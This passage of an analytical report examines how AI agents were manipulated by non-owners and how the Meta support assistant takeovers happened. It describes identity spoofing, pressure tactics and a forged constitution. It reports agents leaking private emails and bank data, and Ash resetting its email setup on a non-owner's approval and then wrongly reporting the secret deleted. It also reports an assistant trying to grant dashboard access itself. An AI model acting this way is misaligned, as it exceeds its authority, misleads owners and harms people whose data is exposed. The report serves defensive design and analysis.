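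A rule that only Chris could order removals would have stopped the bans, because a non-owner asked for them. The rule would not have helped if Chris himself had told Ash to apply the constitution, because his ID would have been genuine and Ash would still have followed the attacker's list. To prevent that, the system would have to control who can edit the constitution or limit which actions its instructions can trigger.

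### Obeying people who weren't the owner

Many of the failures did not involve a false identity. Non-owners asked the agents Doug and Mira to list, create and transfer files, run commands and share emails that might be private. The agents complied with most of these requests, even from people outside the laboratory whom their owner had never mentioned. They seem to have considered whether a request looked harmful without considering whether the person had any right to make it.

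Ash also complied with requests for its email. A non-owner said he was short of time and asked for a list of recent messages. Ash gave him 124 records with senders and subjects, most of them unrelated to him. When he asked for the contents, it gave him the text of nine emails unrelated to him.

Researchers placed invented personal details in a mailbox managed by an agent called Jarvis. Jarvis refused a non-owner's direct request for the owner's Social Security number, but when asked for the complete emails, it disclosed the same number along with bank and medical details. Only the direct request contained an obvious warning sign. An access rule would have treated both requests the same way, because both depend on whether the person requesting the information is allowed to read the owner's mail.

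Ash asked Natalie, a non-owner, for confirmation before one of its most destructive actions, but nobody asked Chris, the only person entitled to approve it. Natalie had emailed Ash an invented password and wanted the message deleted. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so it raised the possibility of resetting its whole email setup. Natalie approved, then approved again when Ash double-checked, and Ash carried out the reset. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but Chris could still see the message on the email provider's website and had to reinstall the email software by hand.

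Sustained pressure also worked on Ash, which had named six researchers in a public post without their consent. One of them complained, rejected each remedy as inadequate and demanded a larger one, until Ash deleted the researchers' details from its memory files and agreed to leave the server. Chris then told Ash it could stay, and Ash immediately agreed. The complaint was justified, but it didn't give the researcher authority over someone else's agent.

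Some of this obedience may have been reasonable. The researchers had told the agents to introduce themselves to other members of the laboratory, and an assistant that ignored everyone except its owner would be little use for email. If an owner hasn't said what colleagues may ask for, there may be no right answer about whether to show one of them a list of files. But giving someone the text of nine unrelated emails would break almost any sensible policy.

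### What the refusals rested on

The agents also refused many improper requests. Whether those refusals would protect an owner in other circumstances depends on what the agent checked.

| Attempt | Basis for the refusal | What it leaves unprotected |
|---|---|---|
| Passing on a fake system announcement, or obeying false administrator commands and text in an image | The content looked like an attack | Improper requests that look ordinary |
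| Forging the sender's address on an email | The agent considered this kind of act unethical and often illegal | Acts that are acceptable for some people and not for others |
| Changing stored email records directly | Jarvis would use only the email program's normal interface | The records themselves, which Jarvis had the technical means to reach |
| Claiming that the owner's accounts had been stolen | The owner's Discord account denied it | An owner whose Discord account really has been stolen |
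| Asking two agents to move a file | Doug recognised a pattern in the requests | Mira, which received the same request and complied |

The agent that received the false administrator commands consistently refused them across more than 14 variations, reasoning correctly that formatting text as a command gives it no authority. However, these attempts were conspicuous, like the emphatic forgeries in Leong's experiments. The study's successful attackers mostly sounded like colleagues with an ordinary problem.

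Jarvis disclosed the owner's bank details to a person and later refused to alter the email records for him. He had no right to see the details or to change the records. Jarvis based its refusal on a sensible rule about how to change data, but that rule didn't depend on who was asking.

Agents checked someone's identity in only one case, when they were told that their owner's accounts had been stolen. A researcher emailed the agents Doug and Mira from his own address, claiming to be their owner, Andy. He wrote that an impostor controlled Andy's Discord and email accounts and that the agents should stop listening to that person. Both agents recognized this as attempted manipulation. They asked Andy on Discord to confirm his identity, and accepted his reply from the reportedly stolen account as proof.

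Shapira and colleagues call this verification circular, since a thief in control of the Discord account would have given the same answer. Refusing was still reasonable, because an unsupported claim from an unfamiliar address is weaker evidence than a known account with a long history. But the agents were wrong to think that the reply had made them safer. Their agreement with each other also added little, because both ran on the same model and trusted the same account.

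When the researcher offered photographs or answers to personal questions, the agents rejected those too. Doug pointed out that the sender controlled this evidence. But an owner who had really lost his accounts could not have regained the agents' trust.

The file request case is more encouraging because the agents corrected a mistake themselves. When Andy told them to deal with their email, they posted summaries of their recent work in a shared channel. Doug warned Mira that the same person had made the same request to them both. Mira accepted the warning, decided to be stricter and asked Andy for guidance. Sharing information can also spread mistakes, as it did when Ash passed on the attacker's constitution.

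These cases don't show whether Claude or Kimi was safer. Ash, which ran on Kimi, accepted a false display name, while Doug and Mira, which ran on Claude, rejected a false email. The attacks were different, and the two Claude agents also carried out most of the non-owners' requests for files and commands.

### The Instagram account takeovers

Meta (2026) announced in March that it was introducing an AI support assistant on Facebook and Instagram that could answer questions and carry out some requests, including password resets. Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who couldn't log in, beginning with selected cases in the United States and Canada.

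In the announcement, Meta promised rigorous testing and safeguards. It also reported that its newer AI systems had prevented an account takeover by detecting a login from a new location, a changed password and edits to the profile.

On 1 June, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access* reported hackers' claims that they had taken over prominent Instagram accounts by asking Meta's AI assistant to change the email address linked to each one. The accounts included those of the Obama White House, the cosmetics retailer Sephora and the most senior enlisted member of the US Space Force. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that attackers had briefly defaced the two government-related accounts with pro-Iranian messages. The hackers also claimed to have taken short usernames with a high resale value.

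The public evidence gives several dates for the breach:

- **March.** Telegram users were already discussing the weakness, according to 404 Media's reporting as relayed in Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026).
- **17 April.** The Office of the Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) gives this as the date of the breach.
- **31 May.** Meta discovered the breach, according to the same listing.
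- **1 June.** A Meta spokesman announced that the company had resolved the problem.
- **5 June.** Meta wrote to state authorities about the breach.

The Maine listing gives no end date, so it doesn't establish that attackers were active throughout the 44 days between the breach and its discovery. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta’s AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) gives 17 April as the date unauthorised access may have begun. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* dates an emergency fix to the evening of 29 May, two days before Meta's stated discovery. Engineers may have changed something before the company understood the breach, or one of the dates may be wrong. Meta's formal notice is the stronger source for the discovery date.

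### How many accounts, and what Meta did

The Office of the Maine Attorney General lists 20,225 affected people, 30 of them in Maine. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general about 37 users there, explains that the company counted users whose passwords somebody had reset through the support tool, who had no two-factor authentication, and whose accounts an unauthorised person had probably entered. Two-factor authentication requires a second proof of identity at login, such as a code from the user's phone. Meta describes the Nebraska figure as an upper bound because some of the logins may have been by the real owners, and the total is probably an upper bound too.

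Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication protected an account. Engadget and The Decoder reported that attackers could get past it, but Meta said an attacker could log in only if the owner hadn't turned it on. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers also said their method had failed against every account with multi-factor protection. Meta and the hackers had no obvious reason to coordinate their stories, so their agreement is stronger evidence than the early reports. Meta's total can't settle the question because it excludes accounts with two-factor authentication by definition.

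The protected accounts may not have been taken over because they also required a code from the owner's phone, a check outside the conversation. The assistant could send an attacker a reset link, but neither the assistant nor the attacker could produce that code.

In its letter, Meta wrote that it disabled the support tool on the day it identified the attack and cancelled all outstanding reset links issued through the faulty route. It required the owners of potentially affected accounts to authenticate again and told them to reset their passwords. Meta planned to correct the check on email addresses before relaunching the tool, and was reviewing similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

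### Two readings of the cause

Meta and the press agree that somebody who didn't own an account gave the assistant an email address that wasn't linked to that account, and the system sent that address what the person needed to reset the password. Press reports also describe the assistant linking the new address to the account, whereas Meta's letter mentions only a reset link sent to an address that wasn't associated with it.

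Many commentators blamed the model. In *High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation* (2026), a Reuters article in Khaleej Times, security experts describe how attackers persuaded the chatbot to reset credentials without verifying who was asking. Threat researcher Ian Goldin told Krebs on Security that the chatbot was like a human support worker who lets a caller talk them into giving away an account. On this view, the model should have recognised that the request was suspicious and refused.

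By Meta's account and two others, the model passed on a request that code should have rejected. Meta wrote in its letter that the AI tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and that, because of a bug in a separate code path, the system didn't compare the new email address with the one on the account. Reuters quotes Brian Westnedge of the security company Red Sift, who called the breach an architectural failure in which the model could take privileged actions without matching access controls. The Decoder, drawing on a security blog, describes the assistant as a confused deputy and reports that the route it used lacked a necessary safeguard.

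The outside experts could see recordings of the conversations but not Meta's software, and a recording of an assistant agreeing to a request looks the same whichever explanation is right. Meta could inspect the software but had a commercial interest in protecting the reputation of its AI. Meta's statement that the tool worked properly also depends on treating the faulty code as separate from the tool. But Meta took that code out of service by disabling the tool, so the two must have been closely connected.

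The missing comparison is the better-supported explanation. Meta admitted this fault in a formal notice to a state authority, and the fault alone is enough to explain the breach. If code had rejected every address that wasn't on the account, the attackers would have received nothing, however helpful the model was. The model may also have judged badly, but that is an inference, because Meta didn't explain in its letter whether the model received the address on file, was instructed to compare the two addresses, or had any power to refuse.

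Records of the assistant's tool calls could help resolve much of this. If the model received both addresses and an instruction to compare them, and sent the link anyway, its judgement failed too. If it received only the new address and relied on other code to check it, it had no comparison to make. If a recovery form without AI also accepted the same request, the fault would have existed without the assistant, although the assistant may have made it easier to find.

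If Meta's account is correct, the breach is a warning about faulty code as well as about language models. The company didn't rely on the model's judgement alone. It had meant code to make the check, and the code failed. Anderson's requirement that a reference monitor check every access applies here, because a rule gives no protection on a route where it doesn't run. Leong's deletion monitor had a comparable fault when it missed shortcuts to other folders.

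### Why better judgement wouldn't have been enough

The attack, as reported, was identity spoofing. The attackers made their request openly, in their own conversation with the assistant, and falsely claimed that someone else's account was theirs. Reuters and The Decoder both describe the attack as prompt injection, but the reported method didn't involve planted instructions.

The difference affects which remedy works. A filter that searches for planted instructions might not flag the message, because an honest person could send almost the same one, as in the salary-file example. A more cautious model could have refused every request to use a new address, but that would have meant refusing honest users too.

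Human staff who had only the conversation would face the same difficulty. Meta's planned check provides independent evidence for users who have forgotten a password but still control their registered mailbox. It doesn't help users who have also lost the mailbox. The Decoder suggests sending a notification to a device the company has already verified, which would help some of them. Users without such a device would still need another form of proof, and accepting weaker proof from them would also make it easier for attackers to get in.

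## Advice for high-stakes decisions

An organisation that wants an agent to reset passwords or pay invoices has to decide who approves those actions, and it can't wait for researchers to test every arrangement. In 2026, national cyber agencies, NIST and several technology companies published advice on this. They have long experience of defending computer systems, but they seldom report tests of what they recommend, and some of the companies sell the products they recommend.

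### Where the advice comes from

The most cautious advice is in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), by the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) and cyber agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. CISA (2026), one of the American agencies, announced it on 1 May. The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. They illustrate the dangers with invented scenarios and acknowledge that methods for evaluating agents' security are immature. In July, ASD (2026) again recommended minimum permissions and human approval for high-impact or sensitive actions. In August, after an incident involving an agent, ASD (2026) advised individuals not to give agents broad access or decision-making authority.

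NIST's guidance is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) presented a draft concept for a project on how agents should identify themselves and get permission to act. In October, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) followed with a set of principles. More than 600 responses to the February paper helped shape them, according to Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization*. NIST wants an agent's permissions kept separate from what the agent decides to try, and wants access decisions to be deterministic. It acknowledges that current standards and technology don't fully meet every principle.

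These sources influence one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than independent findings would be. OpenAI and the cyber agencies both refer readers to NIST's earlier work on network security. *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, describes how AWS responded to a NIST request for advice on securing agents.

The companies also have commercial interests. AWS sells security services for the systems it advises on. OpenAI sells agents, and its guide places responsibility for the outcome on whoever deploys one. Advice that goes against a company's interests deserves more weight. Anthropic made model review the default in Claude Code and promotes it as safer than ordinary manual approval, but still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. This recommendation doesn't help sell the product,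 though it may protect Anthropic from blame.

### Refusing tool calls by default

Gee Rittenhouse, who oversees several security products at AWS, and Eric Johnson, a fellow at the security training organisation SANS Institute, published guidance in September 2026. Their central rule is "The model is never the control", as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*.

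One recommendation is to use default-deny checks, in which a policy engine outside the model refuses every tool call that no rule permits, as Kodathala's gateway does. The engine evaluates each call separately, including what it affects and what would happen if it went wrong.

Rittenhouse and Johnson apply the same reasoning to data. An agent that searches with the user's own permissions can't reveal a record the user isn't entitled to, because the model never receives it. In the salary-file example, the assistant couldn't open the file for the events employee, whatever she said about the finance director.

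They also warn against giving one agent access to sensitive data, contact with the outside world and exposure to untrusted content. Instructions planted in that content can then make the agent send the data out. An agent that handles suppliers' emails could easily have all three, so a company might use one agent to read incoming messages and a second, which can't see those messages, to send payment notices.

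Under the guidance, a person reviews high-impact actions however confident the system is. This is sensible because an attacker who can persuade a model that a request is genuine can probably make it confident as well. Low-impact actions run without review when confidence is high. If that confidence score comes from a model, the guidance still lets the model's judgement determine which low-impact actions a person reviews.

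### What OpenAI leaves to the model

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) divides the work between the model, controls outside it and people:

- **The model** interprets requests, plans the work and asks for help when a task goes beyond its limits. A separate review model can point out ambiguities and recommend escalation.
- **Controls outside the model** enforce limits, such as a maximum payment or a list of approved destinations. OpenAI wants these as close as possible to the thing they protect, so the payment system should enforce the payment limit.
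- **People** approve new commitments and handle serious or ambiguous incidents. Approvers should be told what will change and where any money or data will go, because the name of a familiar tool tells them little.

OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices and finds that the company's document-signing subscription is about to expire. The agent tries to renew the subscription so it can keep working. The vendor is on the approved list and the price is below the limit, so the renewal would pass the ordinary payment checks. But renewing means signing a contract, which nobody asked the agent to do.

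Renewals are a difficult case for fixed rules. If renewals go through a separate tool, code can withhold that tool. If a renewal looks like any other card payment, the rules need another fact, such as an approved invoice that matches the payment. A model might detect that the payment creates a new commitment, but OpenAI advises against relying on such a check alone to prevent anything that must never happen automatically.

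The guide is less clear about how much a reviewing model may decide. OpenAI describes review models as advisory in one place, but elsewhere refers to "guardian agents" that can evaluate and authorise another agent's access. It also recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers, but doesn't say that a person must do it. A company could follow this advice by using a second model, code or an employee, and would get very different protection from each.

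### Routine approvals and tired reviewers

The sources recommend the same main protections: basing an agent's authority on verified identities and recorded permissions instead of claims in a conversation, keeping those permissions narrow, and requiring a person to approve actions that could do serious or irreversible harm. The cyber agencies add that designers or operators must decide in advance which actions need approval. An agent that made this decision itself could avoid review by misjudging an action as minor.

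Anthropic and the cyber agencies disagree about approvals for lower-stakes actions. Anthropic lets a model take over most of a developer's routine approvals. The cyber agencies would limit agents to low-risk work, but they also suggest having several agents approve moderate-stakes actions, and several agents and a person approve high-stakes ones. Agreement between agents is weak protection if they run on the same model and trust the same evidence, as the agents Doug and Mira did in Shapira and colleagues' study.

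The sources also differ on how much to rely on people. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a post from August 2026, warns of approval fatigue and compares it to attacks that send a user repeated login requests until the user accepts one. Anthropic justifies model review in a similar way, citing its study of paid testers.

The cyber agencies recommend human approval before actions where a mistake could do serious harm, such as deleting critical records or sending data out of a network. Deleting critical records should be rare, but an agent that searches the web sends data out with every query. Applying the advice literally would therefore produce the stream of approval requests that NIST warns about.

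Much of this disagreement depends on how often a person has to decide. A developer who sees hundreds of harmless commands a day will probably stop reading them, but an accounts manager who sees two changes of bank details a week, each with the evidence attached, has time to check them. Anthropic's study covered only the developer's situation. NIST mentions the option of having a person approve a whole plan before work starts. This reduces the number of requests, although a plan can't anticipate everything the agent will find.

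None of the sources tests where the limit should be. A company can measure its own limit by occasionally inserting a harmless but clearly improper request and counting how many approvers refuse it.

### A supplier's new bank details

Suppose a company uses an agent to handle emails from suppliers. An email from a packaging supplier's usual address asks the company to send Friday's payment of £48,000 to a new bank account. The supplier may have changed banks, or a thief may have broken into its mailbox. In either case the address is genuine, and the email may be identical.

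The agencies' guidance describes a procurement agent with broad access to financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker who takes over one of its tools can change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because the actions came from a trusted agent. In a safer design, the agent can only request a change to an account.

| Question | Answered by | How |
|---|---|---|
| Which employee is using the agent? | Authenticated session | The company's login system identifies the employee |
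| What does the email ask for? | Model reasoning | The model finds the supplier and new account number, then drafts a change request |
| May this employee and agent submit the request? | Code | A program checks their permissions |
| Does anything look suspicious? | Model reasoning | The model compares the email with earlier ones and lists anything unusual |
| Did the supplier ask for this? | A person | An employee calls a number that was on file before the email arrived |
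| Should the change go ahead? | A second person | A manager approves the exact account number in an authenticated session |
| Can the system change the record? | Code | A program confirms the approval, then copies the account number from it |

The agent may try to skip some of these steps. Vivek Vuppala, who develops AI products for companies, describes such a case in Biometric Update's *A verified user doesn’t give an AI agent unlimited authority*. His team was testing an assistant that could file requests for access to a dashboard. When a tester mentioned that the dashboard's owner was away and the deadline was the next day, the assistant tried to grant the access itself, though nobody had attacked it or told it to do so.

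Vuppala gives the agent a connection that can't change permissions. A separate service makes the change, using the details in the approval record, not the agent's account of them. Before acting, it rechecks that the approver has the necessary authority. For higher-risk requests, the approver has to provide something the agent can't produce, such as a fingerprint or a passkey (a login credential stored on the approver's device). The same design would work for bank details. The company could then test it by sending the same request with and without the manager's approval and confirming that the bank details change only when the manager has approved.

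If the email is fraudulent and the model finds nothing suspicious, the employee still calls the supplier, learns that its account hasn't changed, and stops the request. The model's mistake deprives the company of a useful warning. If the model could approve the change itself, the £48,000 would probably go to the thief.

If the email is genuine and the model marks it as suspicious, the employee makes the same call as before and perhaps asks a few more questions, so the mistake only wastes some time. If the model could reject requests without telling anyone, the supplier might not be paid, and nobody at the company would know why.

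The model might also misread the email and treat the new account as a correction to one invoice, in which case the employee would never receive a change request. The safeguards therefore have to apply whenever money is about to go to a new account, however the model classifies the request, including for one-off payments and newly created suppliers. Otherwise the company could repeat Meta's mistake of leaving a necessary check out of one route.

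An employee who phones a supplier to confirm new bank details can make mistakes too. A thief might first ask the company to update the supplier's phone number, wait a month, and then send the new bank details, so that the employee's call goes to the thief. Changes to contact details therefore need protection similar to that for bank details. During the call, the supplier should read the new account number aloud so that the employee can catch any digit the model copied wrongly.

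### Power to block and power to grant

In the bank-details example, the model can raise a concern but can't approve anything. If C means that the other checks allow a change and M means that the model allows it, a change goes ahead only when

C and M

The model can stop some of the changes that C allows but can't add any. Even an attacker who controls every word the model writes gets no further than the other checks permit. If the model can grant permission by itself, a change goes ahead when

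C or M

The attacker then has to defeat only one of them.

The difference can be large. As an invented example, suppose the other checks miss 2% of fraudulent changes and wrongly stop 1% of genuine ones, while the model misses 10% and wrongly stops 5%. The ranges in the table depend on how often the model and the other checks make mistakes on the same requests.

| | Other checks alone | Model can only block | Model can also grant |
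|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudulent changes allowed, per 1,000 | 20 | 0 to 20 | 100 to 120 |
| Genuine changes stopped, per 1,000 | 10 | 50 to 60 | 0 to 10 |

A model that is worse than the existing checks can still reduce fraud if it can only block. If it can grant, it allows at least five times as much fraud. But blocking may have almost no benefit, because a forgery that passes the other checks may also get past the model.

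Whether a product grants permission or only blocks actions depends on what it replaces. Auto mode grants permission if the developer used to approve each command, because commands can now run without waiting for that approval, but it only adds blocks if the developer had switched permission checks off. OpenAI's Auto-review grants permission when it lets Codex act outside its sandbox.

Anthropic reports that one of its employees asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing, and Claude chose a role with full administrative control. Auto mode detected the mismatch and blocked the action. If the block had been a mistake, the employee would have had to wait or set up the access by hand.

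Blocking also has drawbacks. In the table, staff have to sort out 40 to 50 more genuine changes per 1,000, which takes 10 to 12.5 hours at 15 minutes each. If most warnings turn out to be false, employees will start to ignore them, and the model will have caused the fatigue it was meant to relieve. An outsider could also send crude forgeries in a supplier's name to make the supplier's genuine requests look suspicious and delay its payments.

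A model with no formal power to approve requests can gain it in practice. If the screen shows "no concerns found", a busy employee may skip the phone call, and the model's verdict then replaces the check it was meant to supplement. The company can reduce this risk by showing only the model's warnings and by having the software block approval until someone has recorded the call. After a year without fraud, managers may also be tempted to drop the call, which would remove the protection against the model's mistakes.

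Blocking an action can also be unsafe. The packaging supplier might be changing banks because a thief has taken control of its old account. If the model stops the change and Friday's payment goes ahead, the company will send £48,000 to the thief. When a change is disputed, the system should also hold any payment to the old account until an employee has spoken to the supplier.
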